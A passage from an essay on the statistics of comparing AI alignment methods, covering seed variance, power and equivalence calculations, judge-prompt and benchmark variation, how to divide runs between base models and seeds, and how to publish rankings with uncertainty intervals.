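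Both variances here are for the lead, not the separate scores. Zhang's results suggest how large the second might be. Across the 12 prompts, GLM-5's harmful rate has a standard deviation of 6.1 pp, but the difference between its rate and Sonnet's has a standard deviation of only 2.4 pp. Suppose the lead between two methods varied as much across wordings, and each method had a seed standard deviation of 4 pp, which gives 5.7 pp for the lead. With 25 runs per method and one wording, the standard error of the lead would be 2.7 pp, and more runs could not bring it below 2.4 pp. Using 12 wordings with the same runs would cut it to 1.3 pp without extra training, because the judge can regrade saved answers.

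On average over the 12 prompts, GLM-5's harmful rate is 1.9 pp higher than Sonnet's, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.4 pp that reflects the choice of prompt. The difference is 3.8 pp with the six prompts that tell the judge to check each claim in an answer separately, and practically zero with the six that ask for one overall judgement. Researchers can sample the wording of the prompts, but they should state the type of judgement in the result, as in "GLM-5 gives more harmful answers than Sonnet when the judge checks each claim."

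Sonnet also graded its own answers in this comparison. If it grades them too leniently, the scores on all 12 prompts probably share that bias. Writing more prompts would not remove it, but using a different judge might.

A setting also has to be stated when it has only a few distinct options and readers care about one of them. Gringras found that answers to the same sycophancy questions scored 19.6 percentage points better when models replied in their own words than when they chose from a list. The two formats also used different scoring, so the gap may be weak evidence about the models' behaviour. An average of the two scores would describe neither format, and someone building a chatbot needs the open-ended result. The training budget has to be stated for the same reason. *Selection Is Not Learning* reports a result that covers budgets at or above the default.

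Gringras also treated the choices of benchmark and *scaffold*, the software that turns a model into an agent, as random samples. Using four of each, the study estimated how much of the variation in models' average scores came from stable differences between the models. For five models, the estimate was 25%, with an interval from 0% to 88%. Doubling the number of scaffolds and tripling the number of benchmarks would raise the estimate to about 51%. The interval is too wide to support much beyond Gringras's conclusion that a single combined safety score is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

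The usual alternative to varying evaluation settings is to standardize them. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) recommends standard hardware and software, suitable prompt templates and sampling settings tuned for each model. This makes comparisons in a table fairer and avoids the over-dispersion caused by combining results from papers with different settings. But when every paper uses the same judge prompt, agreement between papers does not show that the ranking would hold with a different prompt.

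### Benchmarks that measure different things

In Gringras's analysis, most of the random variation came from models doing well on different benchmarks. This need not be error. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 models on four benchmarks and found no agreement between the rankings. Grok 4.20 was the most willing to carry out harmful tasks but the least likely to obey instructions that an attacker had hidden in its data. Within the benchmark for hidden instructions, four simulated workplaces ranked the models very similarly, so noise is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. (One of the four benchmarks could hardly agree with anything, because it gave all but one of the fully tested models a score of zero.)

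Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that such disagreement between benchmarks is expected and does not invalidate any of them. A method that reduces obedience to hidden instructions may have no effect on compliance with harmful requests from users, and averaging the two scores would hide the difference.

Disagreement between benchmarks is more worrying when they use the same label. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that rankings for fraud agreed well across benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.84, but those for privacy had a correlation of only 0.29. A better privacy result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of better privacy on another.

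A benchmark can also fail to measure what its name suggests. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. An alignment method that only made a model answer "unsafe" more often could therefore rise in the ranking, and running more seeds would not correct the error.

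## How many seeds and models to run, and how to publish the result

A team that has chosen sound benchmarks and tuned every method equally still has to decide how many models to train. The number depends on how much scores vary between runs and on the smallest difference between methods the team wants to detect.

### Runs needed to find a difference

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two methods on one base model, with a test at the 5% level,

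runs per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (seed standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With a seed standard deviation of 2.5 pp, detecting a difference of 2 pp takes about 25 runs per method. For a difference of 5 pp, the formula gives four runs, which is slightly too few because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. If the team estimates the standard deviation from the same runs, five runs per method give 79% power and six give 88%. All figures in the next table account for estimating it this way.

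| True difference (pp) | Runs per method for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 26 |
| 1 | 100 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, did this calculation late. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, saw no gain in accuracy, and built five more training sets to fix the problem. Then they retrained one configuration with new seeds and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 pp. They would have needed about 11 runs per method to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 pp, at 90% power, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 pp. They lacked the resources for either, and dropped five conclusions they had already written down. They advise repeating one configuration before starting any other comparison.

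More seeds can also reveal a real effect that fewer seeds missed. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a new method with four others and found no significant difference in one noisy environment with five seeds. A simulation based on those seeds estimated the test's power at 33%, even if the other methods' worst-case results were 1.5 times as large as the new method's. Ten seeds would raise the power to 69% and fifteen to 84%. With fifteen seeds, the new method differed significantly from all four others.

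### What five seeds could have found

Li states that five seeds per method gave the comparison of 20 DPO variants 80% power to detect a difference of 1 percentage point (pp), or 0.8 standard deviations. Those two differences are equal only if the standard deviation between runs is 1.25 pp, but the variants' pooled standard deviation is 2.58 pp. With that spread, five seeds per method would detect a 1 pp difference about 9% of the time. They would detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations only 20% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take 26 runs per method.

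With five seeds, a study can detect a difference of about 5 pp with 80% power. Li also corrected for 19 comparisons, which raises the detectable difference to about 9 pp for the study's separate t-tests. Only SimPO, at 11.5 pp below DPO, reached significance. A variant that was truly 4 pp better than DPO would have reached it about one time in eight.

The test could easily have missed an improvement worth having, so the finding that no variant significantly beat DPO is not evidence that they are all equally good. Li's conclusion that practitioners "can safely use vanilla DPO" may still be sensible advice for a team that already has DPO working.

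### Showing that two methods are equally good

To show that two methods perform about equally, a team first chooses a *margin*, the largest difference that it considers too small to matter. An *equivalence test* then starts from the assumption that the methods differ by at least the margin and looks for evidence against it. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction. Both succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. (The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.)

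Among the 20 variants, Hinge finished closest to DPO, 0.11 pp ahead. With the pooled standard error of 1.63 pp, the 90% interval for its lead runs from −2.6 to +2.8 pp, so even this pair fails an equivalence test with a margin of 2 pp.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for the number of runs:

runs per method = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × (standard deviation / margin)²

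This calculation assumes 80% power and two methods that are truly identical. With a standard deviation of 2.5 pp and a margin of 2 pp, it gives 27 runs per method, about as many as it takes to detect a 2 pp difference. If the true difference is 1 pp, which is still inside the margin, the team would need 78 runs per method.

Knopov had earlier compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The average scores were 0.702 and 0.708 on a scale from 0 to 1. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not establish that the methods were equivalent, but Knopov and Shvai estimate that two runs per method would have established equivalence only about 3% of the time. They estimate that 80% power would have required about 12 runs per method, which they call an order-of-magnitude figure because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from four runs.

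The margin should come from the decision at stake, such as how large a gain would justify replacing a working training pipeline. The team also has to fix the margin before seeing any results, because afterwards it can always find one wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from its data but presents them only as limits on how large an effect could still be. For Hinge, the equivalent statement is that the data rule out a difference from DPO of more than 2.8 pp in either direction. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest instead choosing the margin on one part of the data and running the test on the rest.

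### When the spread is only a guess

All these numbers depend on the standard deviation between runs, which a team rarely knows in advance. The team can train a few models as a pilot to estimate it, but small pilots often underestimate it. Knopov and Shvai tested this with 1,000 copies of a small image classifier that differed only in seed. They drew pilots of five runs per method, used the formula to plan an equivalence test with 80% power, and drew fresh runs for the test. Two-thirds of the pilots led to an experiment that was too small, and the actual power was between 60% and 66%.

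They then planned with a cautious estimate of the variance, the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval. This brought the power to between 78% and 80% but took about one and a half times as many runs. In the example above, suppose the standard deviation of 2.5 pp came from a pilot of five runs per method. The cautious estimate would be 3.3 pp, and detecting a 2 pp difference would take 43 runs per method instead of 25.

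A pilot can also miss rare failures. If 5% of runs collapse, there is a 77% chance that five runs include no collapse. Knopov and Shvai warn that two methods can then pass an equivalence test even though one sometimes fails badly.

### Dividing runs between models and seeds

The calculations so far apply to one base model. Most readers want to know which method is better across many models, and for that the method-by-model interaction matters as well. Suppose a team trains both methods on *m* base models with *s* seeds each. Leaving measurement noise aside,

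variance of the average lead = 2 × (interaction variance / *m* + seed variance / (*m* × *s*))

The total number of runs, *m* × *s*, reduces only the seed term. The next table shows three ways to divide 12 runs per method between models and seeds. It assumes a seed standard deviation of 2.5 pp and an interaction standard deviation of 3 pp, which is close to the lower estimate from Li's results at different model sizes.

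| Models × seeds | Standard error of the lead (pp) | Detectable lead, spreads known (pp) | Detectable lead, spread estimated from the leads (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 4.4 | 12 | impossible |
| 4 × 3 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 12 × 1 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

An unlimited number of seeds on one model would reduce the standard error only from 4.4 to 4.2 pp. Spreading the 12 runs over 12 models cuts it to 1.6 pp with the same training compute. It also gives 12 separate leads (last column), whose spread shows how much the result varies between models, which can't be estimated from a single model.

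The analysis has to treat each base model as one observation. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) gives a good example in its equivalence test of two tools for reading a model's internal state. It averages the difference between the tools over seeds within each of ten models, then treats the ten averages as ten observations.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar pattern in 22 benchmarks for AI agents. Each benchmark used only a few scaffolds, and even an unlimited number of extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of ranking models across different kinds of tasks from 0.44 to 0.75.

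### Why some seeds should still repeat

One run on each of 12 models gives the most precise average, but it does not separate the method-by-model interaction from the seed effect. If method A wins on nine models and loses on three, a team cannot tell whether the three losses would happen again after retraining. Without repeat runs, the team also cannot check that changing the seed changes the training.

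A compromise is to use eight models and run a second seed on four of them, which is again 12 runs per method. This raises the standard error from 1.6 to 1.9 pp but gives the team a usable estimate of the seed spread, because two methods with one repeat on each of four models give eight degrees of freedom.

Adding a base model can also take more work than adding a seed, because it requires getting the training working and finding suitable settings. If that work is equivalent to *c* runs per method, the best number of seeds per model is √*c* × (seed standard deviation / interaction standard deviation). With the values above and *c* equal to 5, this gives 1.9, which rounds to two seeds per model.

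Repeated runs need to redo every random step that a user of the method would redo. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) trained "student" models on text written by a "teacher" model, with five seeds per condition. All five students learned from the same text, so the intervals leave out the variation from generating a new dataset. They are adequate for a claim about that dataset but too narrow for a claim about the whole method, including data generation.

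### Which pairs are worth matching

The variance formula assumes that both methods run on the same base models. This pairing removes the base-model effect, which can be large. In Li's experiments, the average score of five methods was 32% on the smallest Qwen model and 82% on the largest. A team that tested one method on small models and the other on large ones would mostly measure the difference between the models.

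Matching seeds is less dependable. *FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training video generators, gives the variance of a matched difference. If both methods have the same spread σ and their scores with the same seed have a correlation of ρ, then over *s* seeds

variance of the average lead = 2σ² × (1 − ρ) / *s*

Running two methods on the same seeds halves the number of runs needed if their scores have a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of zero changes nothing, and a negative one increases the number needed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found matching seeds useful in an economic simulation, where the same seed exposes both treatments to the same random shocks. But two training methods may use the same seed in different ways. In two comparisons of small image classifiers, Knopov and Shvai found correlations of −0.23 and −0.44, although ten pairs are too few to show that either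 differs from zero. Using the same seeds for every method is usually harmless, but a team should not count on it to reduce the number of runs.

### Dropping weak methods early

Giving every method 25 runs wastes most of them on methods that are clearly behind. Adding runs only until the result is clear takes fewer, but the repeated testing makes false findings more likely. If a team compares two equally good methods after every five runs, up to 30, and tests at the 5% level each time, it will find a false difference about 15% of the time.

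Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, designed a test that allows for this. It works as follows:

1. Train every method five times.
2. Shuffle the scores between methods many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.
3. Stop the comparisons in which the real difference is clearly larger.
4. Train the remaining methods five more times and test again, up to a maximum such as 30 runs.

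The limits in step 3 control the chance of finding even one false difference across all methods and rounds. Mathieu and colleagues tried the procedure on reinforcement-learning algorithms that control simulated robots. On one task, five runs were enough to show that SAC beat PPO. On a second task, SAC needed ten runs to beat two other algorithms, and the comparison with PPO used all 30 runs without finding a difference. Mathieu and colleagues describe SAC and PPO as performing equally on that task, but again, failing to find a difference does not show that they are equal.

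A simpler scheme suits a long table. Suppose a team has 20 methods, 60 runs and the same seed spread of 2.5 pp. If it trains each method three times, the difference between any two methods has a standard error of 2.0 pp. The team could instead use the 60 runs in stages, training all 20 methods once, the best eight twice more, and the best three of those another eight times each. The eight new runs per finalist would reduce the standard error of the difference between any two finalists to 1.25 pp. The team should report only these new runs for the finalists, to avoid the winner's curse.

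Dropping methods after a first round can eliminate the best one. If one method is truly 3 percentage points better than 19 equal rivals, it has about an 18% chance of missing the top eight after one run. Keeping 12 methods instead of eight lowers that chance to about 8%. The first round should also cover more than one base model, or it may eliminate a method like SimPO, whose rank depends on the model.

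### What the runs cost

Li puts the cost of the whole study at roughly $705 for about 240 runs on models of up to 7 billion parameters. At about $3 per run, comparing two methods with 25 runs each would cost around $150. The study of subliminal learning used five seeds for each of three base models. Its roughly 1,094 rounds of generating data, training and testing took about 518 hours on consumer graphics cards.

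Experiments on larger models can be affordable if the training is short. Running SHARD 50 times on a 70-billion-parameter model, at 20 GPU-hours per run, would cost $3,000 at Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour. That is a lot for a student but very little for a large AI company.

Pretraining costs far more. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites two recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used one run per method. The paper used three seeds for most of its own results, on models of up to 3.1 billion parameters, and one of those runs diverged. A single run could have been the one that diverged, or it could have succeeded and given no sign that the method can fail.

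### What a single run may claim

A team that can do only one training run can still report results for the specific model it trained. It can report that the model scored 72% on a test, with an interval reflecting the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and that it beat another trained model on the same questions. But the team can't conclude from those numbers that its model's training method is better.

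*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) mostly uses seed 42 for its fine-tuning comparisons, and notes that its intervals account for variation in the test examples but not between training runs. It recommends at least three seeds to settle a close comparison (0.736 against 0.709), but that may be too few. Three seeds per method would give 80% power to detect a difference of this size only if the standard deviation between seeds was below about 0.009.

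*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) labels all its single-run comparisons as descriptive and calls for at least five seeds to confirm them. This is a reasonable default, but a very large lead is stronger evidence than a small one. A team can estimate the spread across seeds from repeated runs of a similar method on a smaller model. If that spread is 2.5 pp, seed variation could easily explain a 3 pp lead between two single runs but is unlikely to explain a 15 pp lead. The team should report the source of its estimate, because spreads can differ between methods and model sizes.

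### How English newspapers printed the school tables

Intervals are of little use if readers never see them. For some years the British government published a score for each secondary school in England that adjusted exam results for the pupils' earlier attainment and background, with a 95% interval beside every score. Leckie and Goldstein (2011) report in *Understanding Uncertainty in School League Tables* that the media usually removed the intervals and sorted the schools by score.

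Leckie and Goldstein looked at the 19 state secondary schools in Bristol. Only seven differed significantly from the national average. Two schools had exactly the same score, 1009.6, one from 47 pupils and the other from 117, but the media's format ranked them sixth and seventh. The school in tenth place had a 95% rank interval from 4th to 16th. Their simulation method gives intervals that are too narrow when several schools are nearly tied, so the true uncertainty was probably greater.

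The 2010 scores in the table described children who had just finished school, but parents choosing a school needed to know how it would do for children taking their exams in 2017. Leckie and Goldstein had found in earlier work that predictions of schools' future scores could distinguish almost no schools from the average or from each other. They now predicted the 2017 scores, assuming a correlation of 0.64 between scores seven years apart, and calculated the chance that each of three schools near their university was the best of the three. The leading school had a 69% chance of being the best in 2010, but only a 44% chance in 2017.

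Some people consult a ranking of alignment methods for a model that is not in the table, so the table should also give a prediction interval for a new model.

### Lists, intervals, tiers or no ranking

A publisher of results has at least four options.

| Format | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | A quick answer | Readers take small gaps for real differences |
| Rank intervals | All the places a method could hold | Wide ranges look unhelpful |
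| Tiers | A shortlist of methods to try | The boundaries are partly arbitrary |
| No ranking | Each method's gain and its interval | Readers may sort the scores themselves |

The experience with school tables suggests printing the rank interval in place of the rank, because a newspaper could delete a separate column of intervals and still have a ranking. If ORPO's only listed rank in Li's comparison is "1 to 14", anyone who copies the table also copies the uncertainty.

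Rankings are easier to read when models are grouped into tiers. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) compared 39 language models on tasks for the German public sector and counted how many had a confidence interval overlapping the leader's. This top tier contained one model for summarising, seven for finding topics and 16 for answering questions. They recommend treating the topic-finding and question-answering rankings as tiers, and point out that someone choosing among 16 similar models can decide on other grounds, such as energy use.

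However, methods don't always fall into neat groups. In Li's comparison, ORPO is clearly better than BetaDPO, but the data cannot separate DPO from either. DPO could share a tier with either method, and grouping it with only one would suggest a difference from the other that nobody has shown. Defining a single top tier of every method that could still be the best avoids this problem. Listing its members alphabetically discourages readers from treating the first name as the winner.

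Foley and Goldstein (2012) recommended prominent "health warnings" on all published league tables in *Measuring success*, a report for the British Academy. They also suggested that the tables would do less harm if schools and police forces used them only internally. An AI company could likewise use a ranking to choose which methods to test further and publish only the follow-up results, but then other research teams could not check the ranking.

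A better way to avoid ranking is to publish each method's gain over a common baseline. Funnel plots do something similar for hospitals. *Displaying random variation in comparing hospital performance* (2011) compared ways of showing results for 97 Dutch hospitals and concluded that funnel plots were easy to interpret, while rank intervals mainly showed how uncertain the ranking was. Publishing gains suits tables in which most methods have one run, because their rank intervals would cover nearly every place.

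Whatever the format, the publisher should release the score of every run so that readers can calculate whichever interval they need. A table of 20 methods with 12 runs each has only 240 scores.

### A complete entry

The entry below is for a hypothetical method, A, in a table of eight methods. The team decided in advance to compare it with DPO. A's leads over DPO on the six models have a standard deviation of 4.9 pp, so their average has a standard error of 2.0 pp. With six models, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors to each side of the average.

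Method A has a significant lead over DPO, yet its rank interval extends to sixth place. This is because the planned comparison is a single test, while the rank interval comes from 56 one-sided tests, each with a much stricter significance threshold.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Deception, share of honest answers to 500 questions not used for tuning |
| Base models | Six open chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from four developers |
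| Runs | Two seeds per model, 12 runs per method, all made after the team had chosen A |
| What the seed changed | Data order and starting values of new weights, both checked |
| Failed runs | 0 of 12, compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% |
| Tuning | 20 settings tried for each method |
| Judge | One judge model, average of three prompt wordings |
| Average score | A 72%, DPO 66%, untrained models 41% |
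| Lead over DPO on each model | +12, +10, +8, +5, +2 and −1 pp |
| Average lead over DPO | 6.0 pp, 95% interval 0.8 to 11.2 pp |
| Margin, set in advance | 2 pp; the data do not show that the lead exceeds it |
| Predicted lead on a new model of this kind, two seeds | −7.7 to +19.7 pp |
| Place in the table | 1 to 6 of 8, simultaneous 95% coverage |
| Claim | A beats DPO on average over models of this kind, but may do worse on any one of them |
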